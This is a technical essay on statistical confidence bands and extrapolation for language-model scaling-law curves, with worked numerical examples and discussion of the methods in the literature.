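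The bias is easy to overlook in a small study. With 15 runs at 10^20 FLOP and noise of 1 per cent of the loss, the estimated best size has a standard error of about 4.5 per cent. The bias is about as large, so a nominal 95 per cent interval would cover the true best size a little under 80 per cent of the time. With ten runs at each size, coverage would fall below 5 per cent.

Badly placed runs cause larger errors than lopsidedness does. An analyst has to guess the best size before centring the runs on it. Czech and colleagues tried a surface with equal exponents, where a centred parabola has no bias, and centred the runs on three times the best token count at every budget. The method then recommended too many tokens. The error was largest on narrow grids, whereas the error from lopsidedness is largest on wide ones. The exponent was still right, because the percentage error was the same at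 every budget. When the centre drifted from the true optimum at the smallest budget to three times the optimum at the largest, the exponent was wrong as well. On the strongly lopsided surface, the two kinds of error together reached almost 35 per cent of the recommended tokens at 10^24 FLOP.

The amount of wasted compute depends on how unequal the exponents are. Czech and colleagues simulated a threefold drift and calculated how much compute the resulting misallocation would waste at the budget of Llama 3's largest model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The waste was 0.2 per cent on a surface fitted to Llama 3, whose exponents are nearly equal, and 8.0 and 10.1 per cent for two multimodal models with more unequal exponents.

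A smooth threefold drift therefore explains little of the 6.5 per cent waste on the real Llama 3 runs. After Czech and colleagues removed runs far off centre and budgets where the parabola had little curvature, the parabola method and the full formula gave almost the same allocation. Similar filtering of the Chinchilla runs reduced the estimated waste from 37.9 to 12.5 per cent.

The parabola method assumes less than the full formula, which is a reason to prefer it, but it is less precise. In simulations with equal exponents and centred runs, where neither method is biased, its exponent estimate had about eight times the variance of the full fit's. But if the Chinchilla formula is wrong, the full fit also estimates a surrogate, and the disagreement between the methods doesn't show which is closer to the real optimum.

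### Whether the surrogate is worth knowing

Some statisticians argue that the surrogate, the best approximation within the chosen family, is the right target. Every formula is an approximation, they say, so an honest interval for the best one is the most anyone can ask for. Abadie and colleagues argue similarly for their lottery data that even if the true relation between unearned income and earnings is curved, the slope of the best line has an economic meaning and lets researchers compare studies.

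The argument is somewhat persuasive for scaling curves. If two architectures have true curves that differ by a constant, and a team trains both at the same budgets, the fitted lines will differ by that same constant, apart from noise, because the approximation errors cancel. So the team can rank the architectures correctly even though the formula is wrong for both.

The line also predicts single runs inside the range tolerably well on average. Its typical approximation error, 0.009, is slightly smaller than the noise in one run. A prediction interval of about ±0.026, based on the residuals, would contain 95 per cent of new runs spread evenly over the range. But it would contain only 74 per cent of new runs at 10^22 FLOP, the largest budget and usually the one the developer cares about, compared with about 95 per cent at 10^20.

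David Freedman raised the main objection in 2006. As Gao and Ding recount it, he pointed out that robust standard errors measure an estimate's uncertainty but don't make its target meaningful. Gao and Ding conclude that researchers must first check that the parameters of a wrong model have a useful interpretation. In their own field, randomised experiments, randomisation often lets them show that a regression coefficient equals an average treatment effect even when the regression model is wrong. No comparable result shows that the slope of a misspecified scaling line equals a property of the training recipe, and the example of the two teams shows why we shouldn't expect one.

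The researcher also has some choice of surrogate. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) studies models with more conditions than unknown constants, where the researcher must decide how much weight to give each condition. If the model is slightly wrong, different weights lead to different estimates with the same standard error. The range of attainable estimates widens with the square root of the J-statistic, a standard measure of how badly the conditions conflict. For any hypothesis, a researcher can find weights that produce a t-statistic of at least √J against it.

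The theorem doesn't apply directly to an ordinary least-squares line, which has only as many conditions as constants. But a scaling analyst has similar freedom to weight runs by compute, drop the smallest models, or replace squared errors with a Huber loss. These choices mostly affect precision when the formula is correct, but when it is wrong they also change which curve the fit estimates, and the standard error doesn't account for that.

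The surrogate is therefore a reasonable target for comparing recipes when the budgets, weights, and fitting criterion are the same. An analyst who reports a band for it should list these choices beside the band, because changing any of them changes the curve being estimated.

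## Allowing for approximation error inside the observed range

A band meant to cover the true curve has to account for approximation error. The analyst can add terms to the formula until the error is too small to matter, estimate the error and subtract it, or assume a limit on how sharply the curve bends and widen the band by the largest error that limit allows. Each method relies on an assumption about the curve that she can't fully check with her runs.

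### Adding terms until the error is negligible

Undersmoothing keeps the usual formula for the band but fits more terms than is best for prediction. The approximation error becomes negligible relative to the standard error only if the number of terms, k, grows faster than n^(1/(2s+1)), the best rate for predicting a curve of smoothness s from n observations.

This does not determine which k to use with 200 runs. Belloni and colleagues say they know of no practical rule, backed by theory, that gives the right amount of undersmoothing. They mention an ad hoc rule, which is to choose k by cross-validation and then multiply it by a factor that grows with n. In the running example, cross-validation would choose about five terms. Multiplying by log log n would raise that to eight, and multiplying by log n would raise it to 26. Both choices are valid under the theory for an interval at a single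 budget, although the standard errors with 26 terms are about 1.8 times as large as with eight.

Kang (2020), in *Inference in Nonparametric Series Estimation with Specification Searches*, collects other rules of thumb from econometrics. One is to add terms until the standard error is large compared with the remaining changes in the estimate. Another is to add terms until the variance jumps, and then add a few more. The analyst still has to decide what counts as large, or how many more terms to add.

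### Allowing for a search over k

An analyst who tries several values of k and picks one after seeing the results is more likely to report a misleading band. Kang corrects for this with the larger multiplier described earlier, which the bootstrap computes over every candidate k as well as every x. In large samples, the resulting band has at least its stated coverage whichever candidate the analyst picks.

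This holds only if the chosen fit has negligible approximation error, though the other candidates may be biased. The analyst also has to fix the list of candidates in advance. Kang suggests starting the list at the cross-validated k and extending it to some multiple of k, but the proofs don't cover a list chosen from the same data.

The extra width is moderate. Kang reanalysed a study of Swedish men's working hours that had reported 11 specifications. Allowing for the search across them raised the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.50 for a single quantity, the response of hours to wages. Treating the specifications as 11 separate tests would have required 2.84, but a smaller multiplier is enough because their estimates are correlated.

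Kang also simulated 200 observations from each of three curves and fitted quadratic splines with seven candidate values of k. With the cross-validated k, the adjusted band covered the whole curve 97 and 96 per cent of the time for two of the curves but only 75 per cent for the third, which has a sharp peak. Moving two steps up the list raised that to 97 per cent and made the band about 7 per cent wider. The larger multiplier therefore doesn't replace undersmoothing. (Unadjusted bands covered the curves only 16 to 42 per cent of the time, but they seem to use the pointwise multiplier of 1.96, so the search is not the only reason they did so badly.)

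### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

The straight line in the running example is biased because it has no x² term. The analyst could estimate that term, calculate the bias from omitting it, and subtract that bias from the line. The corrected line is identical to the three-term fit, and its standard error at 10^22 FLOP is 0.0021 instead of 0.0014 because the estimated correction adds noise. If she corrected the line but kept the old standard error, her 95 per cent interval would cover the true value only 81 per cent of the time.

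*Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) discusses the same problem for local regression, which fits a line or parabola only to observations near the point of interest. Bias-corrected intervals often had poor coverage there too. Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2014) showed that coverage improves greatly when the standard error includes the noise in the bias estimate, a method they called robust bias correction.

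The correction can itself be wrong, because three terms fit the invented curve exactly but don't fit every curve whose second derivative stays between −0.06 and 0.06. For those curves, the remaining error at 10^22 FLOP can reach 0.0083, nearly four standard errors. The error is largest for a curve that flattens up to about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP and then steepens, or the reverse. Fitting the parabola only to nearby runs reduces this error. For splines and separate pieces, *Large Sample Properties of Partitioning-Based Series Estimators* derives formulas for the bias and ways to correct it. Kang regards these corrections as an alternative to undersmoothing but leaves their use with a cross-validated k to future work.

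### Widening the interval by a bound on the bias

A bias-aware interval accepts that some bias remains and allows for it openly. Armstrong and Kolesár build one as follows:

1. Choose a bound M on the absolute value of the curve's second derivative.
2. Compute the largest bias the estimate could have at x for any curve within that bound.
3. Divide it by the standard error to get a ratio t.
4. Report the estimate plus or minus the standard error times the 95th percentile of |N(t, 1)|, the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and variance one.

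The multiplier is 1.96 when t = 0, 2.18 when t = 0.5 and 2.65 when t = 1. From about t = 1.5 it is t + 1.645. The constant is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because a bias can push the estimate in only one direction, so only one tail of the noise matters.

A least-squares estimate is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so its bias can be written as a weighted average of the curve's second derivative. For the straight line at 10^22 FLOP (x = 1),

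bias = −∫ ¼(1 − u)(1 + u)² g″(u) du, with u running from −1 to 1.

The weight never changes sign, so the bias is largest when the curve bends by the full M in the same direction everywhere. That largest bias is M/3, or 0.02 when M = 0.06. The invented curve is this worst case. With a standard error of 0.0014, t is about 14 and the half-width is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.0014, or about 0.022. If the fitted value is 0.780, the interval runs from 0.758 to 0.802 and just includes the true value of 0.800.

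The interval is this wide because one line through all 200 runs is a poor estimator when the curve may bend. If the analyst fits the line only to her largest runs, covering the last h units of x, the maximum bias is Mh²/12 and the standard error is 0.002/√h. A shorter window therefore reduces the bias but increases the standard error. The largest possible mean squared error is smallest when the bias is half the standard error, which is why intervals of this kind usually multiply the standard error by 2.18. With M = 0.06, the best window contains the 53 runs above about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, and the half-width falls to 0.006.

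The table compares 95 per cent intervals for the average log loss at 10^22 FLOP. The last column gives the lowest coverage across all curves whose second derivative stays within ±0.06.

| Fit | Runs used | Half-width | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, bias ignored | 200 | 0.003 | 0% |
| Line, bias-aware | 200 | 0.022 | 95% |
| Line, bias ignored | 53 | 0.0054 | 92% |
| Line, bias-aware | 53 | 0.0060 | 95% |
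| Line, undersmoothed | 26 | 0.0076 | 95% |
| Parabola, robust bias correction | 53 | 0.0081 | 95% |

The interval with robust bias correction is about 35 per cent longer than the bias-aware one from the same runs. Armstrong and Kolesár found a difference of about 30 per cent across several common ways of weighting the observations. They also show that no other method can produce intervals much shorter than the bias-aware ones while covering the same class of curves.

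Armstrong and Kolesár argue that undersmoothing still involves a choice of M but leaves it implicit. The 26-run interval has at least 94 per cent coverage as long as the second derivative stays below about 0.20, so trusting the interval in effect means accepting that bound. A bias-aware interval with M = 0.20 has the same half-width, 0.0076, and the full 95 per cent coverage.

A bound that is too small does more harm than one that is too large. If the analyst assumed M = 0.02 when the truth was 0.06, her interval would cover the true value about 75 per cent of the time. If she assumed 0.18, the interval would be only 25 per cent wider than necessary, because the best half-width grows as M^(1/5). Armstrong and Kolesár found almost the same figures in simulations with 500 observations. The default settings of a widely used package for robust bias correction, which choose the window from the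 data, did far worse, with coverage of 0.1 per cent for one of the more strongly curved functions.

A similar calculation gives a band for the whole curve. The analyst divides her range into four equal parts and fits a separate line to the 50 runs in each. With M = 0.06, the bias does not exceed 0.44 standard errors at any x. The simulated multiplier for four separate lines is about 2.9, and adding 0.44 to it gives a slightly cautious band with a half-width of about 0.0095 at 10^22 FLOP. The three-term band has a half-width of about 0.006 there, but its coverage is guaranteed only if the curve is quadratic. Replacing that assumption with a limit on curvature makes the band roughly 70 per cent wider.

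Wider intervals also rule out fewer wrong answers. Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, defines a "dead zone" that extends twice the bias bound on each side of the true value. Inside it, no honest method can be guaranteed to reject a wrong value more often than its 5 per cent error rate. For the line through all 200 runs, the dead zone extends 0.04 each way, which at the upper end of the range is as large as the effect of tripling the compute. More runs won't shrink it if she still fits a single line to all of them. For the 53-run line, the dead zone extends only 0.003 each way, and more runs would let her shrink it further by shortening the window. Freeman recommends reporting this distance beside the interval.

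### Choosing a bound on curvature

The analyst can't reliably estimate M from her runs, because some bends that matter are too small to detect consistently. Suppose the true curve is the quadratic plus a smooth bump 0.005 high that spans a fourfold range of compute in the middle of the data. The bump extends beyond the three-term band, whose half-width there is about 0.003. About 30 runs fall on the bump. If she knew where to look, she would detect it about half the time with a 5 per cent test. But about seven such bumps could fit in the observed range, and after correcting for the search across those locations, she would detect it less than a quarter of the time. A procedure that narrows the band whenever the data look smooth would therefore usually narrow it here and miss part of the true curve.

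In 1997, Mark Low proved a general result of this kind for a probability density at a single point. As Genovese and Wasserman explain in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, an interval that is honest for all densities with k bounded derivatives must have an average length of at least order n^(−k/(2k+1)), even when the true density is much smoother. An interval whose length the analyst fixes before seeing the data does equally well, apart from a constant factor. They extend the result to bands for regression curves. The analyst can use the data to centre the band, but the roughest curve she allows determines its width.

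They also work out the case where she allows every possible curve. The best she can do, up to a constant factor, is to put a fixed margin around each run's measured outcome. With 200 runs and noise of 0.01, that margin is ±0.037. It doesn't cover budgets between the runs, and it grows slowly as she adds runs.

Genovese and Wasserman propose a weaker guarantee. When the true curve is close to a simple family on average but has isolated spikes, the band may cover a simpler surrogate curve instead of the true one. Their procedure tests a series of families from simplest to most complex and centres the band on the first that passes. Many analysts already work this way informally. The guarantee is reasonable for someone who cares only about the main trend, but it would not help a developer whose next model falls on a spike.

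Outside knowledge can supply a bound for scaling curves. If the loss follows a power law with a floor and exponent a, the second derivative of log loss in x is at most 5.3a², whatever the floor. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, this limit is about 0.126. An analyst could use it as M even if the formula is wrong, as long as the true curve's second derivative never exceeds it. The half-width at 10^22 FLOP would then be about 0.007, compared with 0.006 for M = 0.06.

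### Curves that look alike at every scale

An analyst who is willing to rule out hidden bumps can learn more from the data. *Confidence bands in density estimation* (Giné and Nickl, 2010) introduced a condition now called self-similarity. Applied to a fit with 2^j pieces, it requires the largest approximation error to lie between b₁2^(−js) and b₂2^(−js) for every j above some starting level. The upper limit is an ordinary smoothness assumption. The lower limit is new and rules out curves that look very smooth at a coarse scale but are rough at a finer one.

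For the invented curve, each doubling of the number of pieces in the linear spline cuts its typical approximation error by a factor of four. An analyst who can measure the error at a coarse scale can therefore predict it at a finer one. With the bump added, the largest error would fall to about 0.005 and stay there until the pieces became narrower than the bump.

Giné and Nickl use half the data to choose the amount of smoothing by Lepski's method and the other half to estimate the curve. Lepski's method takes the smoothest fit that differs from every rougher fit by no more than noise could explain. They prove that the resulting band is honest and that its width adapts to the unknown smoothness at nearly the best possible rate. Their proof excludes a set of curves that is small in a topological sense, but such curves may not be rare in practice. They advise against using the bands until someone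 has studied their performance in finite samples.

Chernozhukov and colleagues later made the approach more practical by using their anti-concentration bound instead of an extreme-value limit and by using the bootstrap to carry out Lepski's method. Bull's *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) shows that self-similarity is necessary and sufficient for adaptive bands.

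The analyst still has to choose a constant. Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, calls it ε, which is roughly the ratio of the lower limit on the approximation error to the upper limit. He proves that any band that adapts to the unknown smoothness s must be wider by a factor of order ε^(−1/(2s+1)), and that ε can't be chosen from the data. For s = 2, making ε ten times smaller widens the band by 58 per cent. Having to choose ε has the same effect as knowing s and replacing the bound M with M/ε, so the analyst has exchanged one untestable constant for another.

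Armstrong and Kolesár suggest a simpler rule of thumb based on a similar idea, which is to fit a fourth-degree polynomial to all the data and use its largest second derivative as M. They conjecture that this works when the curve is no rougher locally than it is overall. Coverage was between 94 and 96 per cent for two of their simulated curves. In the running example, the rule would usually give a conservative bound, between 0.06 and 0.2. The bound would be imprecise because the estimated second derivative at either end has a standard error of 0.10.

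### Using the direction of the curve

Giné and Nickl note that assumptions about a curve's shape can also make adaptive bands possible. For scaling data, the natural assumptions are that loss falls as compute grows and that the curve is convex on logarithmic axes, so it never gets steeper as compute grows. A power law with a floor has both properties.

If the true curve is decreasing, the analyst can lower the band's upper edge at each budget to the lowest value it takes at any smaller budget, and raise the lower edge to the highest value it takes at any larger budget. This never reduces coverage. It changes nothing in the running example, because the curve falls so steeply that both edges already slope downwards.

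Convexity is more useful because it fixes the sign of the bias. A straight line through a convex curve is too low at the ends, so at 10^22 FLOP its bias lies between −0.02 and zero instead of between −0.02 and 0.02. The analyst can raise the estimate by 0.01 and allow for an error of 0.01 either way, which cuts the half-width from 0.022 to 0.012.

Together, the two assumptions give an interval at 10^22 FLOP without using M. For the lower limit, she fits a line to her largest 50 runs and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which is safe because the line is too low on average. For the upper limit, she averages her largest five runs and adds 1.96 standard errors, which is safe because smaller models have higher losses. Each limit fails at most 2.5 per cent of the time. The interval is typically about 0.019 wide, compared with 0.012 for the bias-aware interval with M = 0.06.

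Convexity is an assumption, though, and some curves are not convex throughout. McCourt and colleagues found curves that bend the other way in models trained on faulty hardware, and some benchmark curves start flat before they improve.

### What a specification test can detect

A specification test checks whether the data contradict the chosen formula. The simplest version adds a term to the formula and tests whether its coefficient differs from zero. In the running example, the x² coefficient would be more than 12 standard errors from zero, so the test would reject the straight line every time.

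Small errors are harder to find. In the earlier example, the straight line is off by only 0.001 at 10^22 FLOP. The table compares the coverage of the line's 95 per cent interval at that budget with the chance that a 5 per cent test detects the missing term, which is again assumed to be a multiple of x².

| Runs | Coverage of the true value | Chance that the test detects the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 7% |
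| 400 | 83% | 15% |
| 1,600 | 48% | 43% |
| 3,600 | 15% | 77% |

With 1,600 runs, the interval misses the true value more than half the time, and the test still fails to reject the formula more than half the time. This test is the best case for the analyst, because it is designed to detect exactly the kind of error that is present. A test for many shapes of error at once would have less power against this one, and a test for an x² term could miss a narrow bump altogether.

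Passing the test doesn't make the interval more reliable either. With evenly spaced runs and normal noise, the estimated x² coefficient is independent of the fitted line, so among 1,600-run studies that pass, the interval still covers the true value only 48 per cent of the time. A pass therefore doesn't justify leaving the approximation error out of the band, although a rejection is good evidence that the formula needs another term.

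## What can be said beyond the largest run

The analyst's largest run used 10^22 FLOP, so she has no runs at 10^24 FLOP (x = 2). The curve still has a definite value there, which anyone with enough money could find by training the models and averaging their losses, but her data don't determine that value.

A second curve shows why. It equals g(x) up to x = 1 and g(x) + 0.1(x − 1)³ beyond it, and the two pieces have the same slope and second derivative where they meet. At 10^24 FLOP, the second curve gives a log loss of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for g. Any run at or below 10^22 FLOP has the same distribution of outcomes under both curves, so no test can tell them apart, however many of these runs the analyst has. An interval with 95 per cent coverage under each curve must contain both 0.66 and 0.76 at least 90 per cent of the time, so it must usually be at least 0.1 wide. A larger coefficient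 than 0.1 would require a wider interval, and no finite width is enough for every smooth curve.

Statisticians say the curve is not identified outside the range of the data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) conclude in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that any guarantee beyond that range needs additional assumptions.

The band theorem of Belloni and colleagues covers only the set of inputs from which the runs come, and its condition on the approximation error applies only on that set. The analyst can't extend the band to 10^24 FLOP by declaring a wider range. None of her runs exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so a B-spline that is non-zero only above that point would equal zero at every run, and its coefficient could take any value without changing the fit.

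### The same fits at 10^24 FLOP

The analyst can still evaluate a fitted series at x = 2 and compute a standard error. The table shows the results for four fits to her 200 runs. The standard errors account only for noise. The true log loss at 10^24 FLOP is 0.66.

| Fit | Standard error at 10^22 | Standard error at 10^24 | Prediction at 10^24 with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0014 | 0.0025 | 0.55 |
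| Three-term polynomial | 0.0021 | 0.009 | 0.66 |
| Eight-term linear spline | 0.0035 | 0.021 | 0.62 |
| Eight-term polynomial | 0.006 | 6.3 | 0.66 |

The line has the smallest standard error but is furthest from the true value, missing it by 0.11. The robust formula raises the line's standard error to 0.0038, and the true value is still 29 standard errors away.

The eight-term polynomial has the opposite problem. It can match the true curve exactly, so its 95 per cent interval has the right coverage, but the interval extends about 12 units either side of the prediction in the natural log of the loss. The loss could therefore be up to 200,000 times higher or lower than predicted. For comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats.

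The eight-term spline has as many terms as the other fit, but its standard error is 300 times smaller because it continues its last straight segment. That segment is too steep for the flattening curve, so the prediction is 0.04 too low and a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value about half the time. Within the range of the data, an analyst would have little reason to prefer either fit.

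Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, compute the largest possible ratio of error outside the observed range to error inside it, for any basis. Applying the same idea to the single point x = 2 gives a factor of 3.6 for the straight line, 12.8 for the three-term polynomial and about 8,800 for the eight-term one. An eight-term polynomial error with a typical size of 0.001 inside the range, too small to notice on a plot, could therefore reach 8.8 at 10^24 FLOP.

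A more flexible family thus gives a wider band beyond the data, but the width does not measure how much the analyst should doubt the curve. The three-term fit does well here only because the invented true curve is a quadratic. The power law with a floor of 1.45 nats stays within 0.0002 of that quadratic over the observed range and gives 0.654 at 10^24 FLOP. If the power law were the truth, the three-term interval would cover that value about 90 per cent of the time with 200 runs and almost never with 20,000. At 10^26 FLOP the two curves are 0.03 apart.

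### Limits from curvature and shape

An analyst who doesn't trust any formula can extend the earlier bound M on the curve's second derivative beyond the data. Taylor's theorem then keeps the curve close to its tangent at the largest run. At a distance h beyond that run,

g(1 + h) = g(1) + h g′(1), give or take Mh²/2.

In the running example, g(1) is 0.80 and the slope there is −0.17, so the tangent reaches 0.63 at 10^24 FLOP. With M = 0.06, the allowance is 0.03 and the limits are 0.60 and 0.66. The true curve bends upward by the full amount allowed, so it lies on the upper limit. The allowance grows with the square of the logarithmic distance, reaching 0.12 at 10^26 FLOP.

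These limits assume that the analyst knows the height and slope at 10^22 FLOP, but she has to estimate both. If she fits a line to her largest 60 runs and extends it to 10^24 FLOP, the bias there can be as large as 0.050, and the standard error is 0.0098. A bias-aware interval then has a half-width of about 0.066, eleven times the half-width at 10^22. With a hundred times as many runs, she could use a shorter window and reduce the half-width to about 0.043. More runs at or below 10^22 FLOP can never reduce it below 0.03, because they give no information about curvature above 10^22.

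The analyst can also bound the loss without M by making assumptions about the curve's shape. If the curve is convex, it lies above its tangent, so the log loss at 10^24 FLOP is at least 0.63. If the curve also keeps falling, the log loss is at most 0.80, its value at the largest run. If she allows for noise as she did at 10^22 FLOP, the interval typically runs from 0.59 to 0.81, which corresponds to a loss between 1.8 and 2.25 nats.

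The band beyond the largest run is wide, but the assumption that the best attainable loss doesn't rise with compute is well justified, because a developer could always leave part of a larger budget unspent. The argument doesn't apply to a fixed training recipe, whose loss might rise if training becomes unstable at a larger size or repeats the text too often.

A known minimum loss would replace convexity as the source of the lower limit. If the entropy of the text were at least 1.5 nats, the limits on the log of the loss would be 0.41 and 0.80. Such a minimum is hard to find because trained models give only upper limits on the entropy, and an analyst who uses a published minimum is again relying on a fitted formula.

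### Letting the data set the limits

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the curve's q-th derivative stays within the same bounds outside the observed range as inside it. The analyst chooses q but does not have to choose M. For q = 1, the slope beyond the data must lie between the smallest and largest slopes within the observed range. For q = 2, the same holds for the second derivative.

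With a single input, they build the bounds as follows:

1. Pick an anchor point inside the data, and write the curve at the new input as a Taylor expansion around that anchor.
2. Take every term below order q from the curve at the anchor.
3. In the last term, replace the unknown derivative with the largest value it takes anywhere in the data. The result is an upper bound. Using the smallest value gives a lower bound.
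4. Repeat for every anchor, and keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound.

They prove that every curve satisfying the assumption lies within these bounds. The bounds can't be any tighter, because some of those curves come arbitrarily close to them. Within the range of the data, the upper and lower bounds both equal the curve itself, so the method changes nothing there.

To build a confidence interval, the analyst estimates both bounds and allows for sampling error in each, for example with the bootstrap. If each bound is on the wrong side of the curve at most 2.5 per cent of the time in large samples, the interval covers the curve at least 95 per cent of the time. A prediction interval for a new run extends from the lower bound for a low quantile of the outcomes to the upper bound for a high quantile.

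In the running example, the slope rises from −0.29 at 10^18 FLOP to −0.17 at 10^22. The best anchor is the largest run, which gives first-order limits at 10^24 of 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 and 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63. The true value of 0.66 lies above both because the curve keeps flattening, reaching a slope of −0.11 at 10^24, outside the range of slopes in the data.

The same failure occurs with any strictly convex curve. Such a curve has its flattest observed slope at the largest run and flattens further beyond it, so it always rises above the first-order upper limit. Convexity gives that same tangent, 0.63, as a lower limit. Both assumptions can hold only if the curve becomes a straight line exactly where the data stop, which would be a strange coincidence. First-order bounds are therefore a bad choice for a scaling curve with a floor.

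Second-order bounds do much better here. The second derivative of the invented curve is 0.06 everywhere, so both limits equal 0.80 − 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.66, the true value. The analyst would report no uncertainty from extrapolation, although she is predicting a hundred times beyond her data. If the truth were the power law with a floor of 1.45 nats, the second derivative would range from 0.055 to 0.061 within the data and fall to 0.045 at 10^24 FLOP. The limits would be 0.656 and 0.658, and the true value of 0.654 would lie just outside. An error of 0.0015 is harmless, but the analyst could not detect it from the limits, which are only 0.003 apart.

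In practice, noise would matter more than this small error. The analyst has to estimate the largest and smallest values of the second derivative, and with a fourth-degree polynomial the standard error of the estimated second derivative is 0.10 at the end of the range. That alone adds 0.05 to the uncertainty at 10^24 FLOP. Noise also tends to make the largest estimate too high and the smallest too low, which widens the bounds.

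### How the extrapolation bounds performed

Pfister and Bühlmann show by example that a good fit doesn't guarantee good extrapolation. They simulated one data set from a straight line and another from a curve, then fitted a line to each. The typical residuals were 0.31 and 0.30, so the fits looked equally good, but the line extrapolated well only in the first case. First-order bounds covered the truth in both cases, because both examples satisfied the assumption those bounds rely on.

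Their larger simulations used piecewise linear functions of two or eight inputs, with a stretch of each input missing from the data. They chose the slopes so that the first-order assumption held. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,600, the estimated bounds approached the true ones when the underlying fit was a random forest, a support vector machine or a neural network. The bounds did not approach the true ones with a straight-line fit, because a line can't match the function even where there are data.

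They also divided the gap between the two bounds by the size of the noise to score how much a prediction depends on extrapolation. Ranking points by this score let them identify about 75 per cent of the points before prediction error began to climb. Ranking by distance from the nearest observation identified only 50 per cent, because some distant points are easy to predict.

The tests on real data involved predicting the mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown and the age of abalone from measurements of their shells. Each test split the data into eight groups ordered by crown area or shell length, and held out one group at a time. Standard 80 per cent prediction intervals, including conformal ones, covered too few of the held-out observations in some groups. The extrapolation-aware intervals kept their coverage in these groups but were somewhat too wide.

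Pfister and Bühlmann take this as evidence that their assumption holds in both data sets, but acknowledge that no one can check it in general. For scaling laws, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the smallest and largest of the eight groups ordered by size lie outside the range of the others. The other six have data on both sides, which makes predicting them much easier than predicting a model a hundred times larger than any yet trained.

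### Very smooth curves and noisy inputs

The second curve at the start of this section departs from g only above 10^22 FLOP, and its third derivative jumps at that point. An analyst could rule out such curves by assuming that the true curve is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. The values of an analytic curve on any interval determine it everywhere else, so noise-free data across an interval would be enough to extrapolate it exactly.

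Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, work out what noise does to this. They measure smoothness by a number ρ, the size of an ellipse in the complex plane within which the function stays analytic and bounded. With data on the interval from −1 to 1, extrapolation to a point x is possible only if

x < (ρ + 1/ρ)/2.

Reaching x = 2 requires ρ above 3.73. If the errors in the data are at most ε, the error at x shrinks only as a fractional power of ε, and that power falls to zero as x approaches the limit set by ρ. The power law with a floor of 1.45 nats has a ρ of nearly 13, so reducing the errors in the data tenfold would reduce the error at 10^24 FLOP about threefold.

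Demanet and Townsend also show that no other method, linear or not, can improve on this by more than minor factors. They fit a least-squares polynomial and limit its degree, because the effect of noise grows exponentially with the degree. For errors of 1 to 3 per cent and a curve as smooth as this one, their formula gives a degree of one or two, compared with seven for the eight-term polynomial in the table. If the noise is independent from run to run, the estimate converges to the truth as runs accumulate, which isn't possible with a limit on curvature alone.

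Other methods rely on random variation in the data. Engelke and colleagues describe engression, which assumes that noise enters through the input, so that a run behaves as if it had slightly more or less compute than recorded. Unusually good runs at the largest budget would then show the curve slightly beyond that budget. In the running example, noise of 0.01 in log loss corresponds to about a 1.3-fold change in compute near the largest budget. Even a run three standard deviations better than average would show the curve only up to about 2.3 times 10^22 FLOP, while the analyst needs to extrapolate by a factor of 100.

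*Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) instead transforms inputs and outcomes to a common scale and assumes a simple relationship between their extreme values. Its guarantees hold beyond the data up to a distance that depends on the sample size. The approach suits inputs such as rainfall, which will eventually exceed any recorded value by chance. Compute budgets have no natural distribution whose tail could guide the extrapolation, because researchers choose them.

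Information from outside the study can help more. Hay and Sharon use an "anchor", a rough guess at the curve in the unobserved region with a guaranteed maximum error. Pfister and Bühlmann's anchor points are something different. If the extrapolated fit is further from the guess than that maximum error, Hay and Sharon move it to the nearest value within the limit. They prove that this never increases the error if the guarantee is correct. Suppose an analyst uses another laboratory's models to guess a log loss of 0.64 at 10^24 FLOP, and is sure that her own recipe would come within 0.05 of that. Her straight line gives 0.55, so she raises it to 0.59. If the true value is 0.66, this reduces her error from 0.11 to 0.07. The improvement comes entirely from the other laboratory's large run and her confidence that the two recipes are similar.

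### A break after the last run

All these assumptions require some feature of the observed range to persist beyond it, and a sudden change in the curve can remove that feature. Suppose the invented curve continues as before up to 10^23 FLOP, ten times the largest run, where the log loss is 0.72. In one case, the loss then stops falling, perhaps because the useful text has run out, and is still 0.72 at 10^24. In the other, the slope doubles and the log loss falls to 0.58 at 10^24. The table shows which limits would contain each outcome, ignoring sampling error.

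| Assumption | Limits at 10^24 | No break (0.66) | Loss stops falling (0.72) | Slope doubles (0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | 0.66 | Yes | No | No |
| Second derivative within ±0.06 | 0.60 to 0.66 | Yes | No | No |
| Slope no more extreme than in the data | 0.51 to 0.63 | No | No | Yes |
| Second derivative no more extreme than in the data | 0.66 | Yes | No | No |
| Falling and convex | 0.63 to 0.80 | Yes | Yes | No |
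| Falling, with a loss of at least 1.5 nats | 0.41 to 0.80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the widest limits contain all three outcomes. The first-order bounds contain the outcome in one case that violates their assumption, but only by luck. Even the widest limits would miss the outcome if training became unstable and the large model ended with a higher loss than the small ones.

Assuming an analytic curve doesn't help either, because a break can be smooth and still be too sharp to predict from the runs before it. A sharper bend in a smoothly broken power law lowers ρ. For a bend centred on 10^23 FLOP, Demanet and Townsend's method could reach 10^24 only if most of the change in slope were spread over more than three orders of magnitude of compute. About a fifth of the change would then have happened by the largest run, so the data would include part of the bend to extrapolate from.

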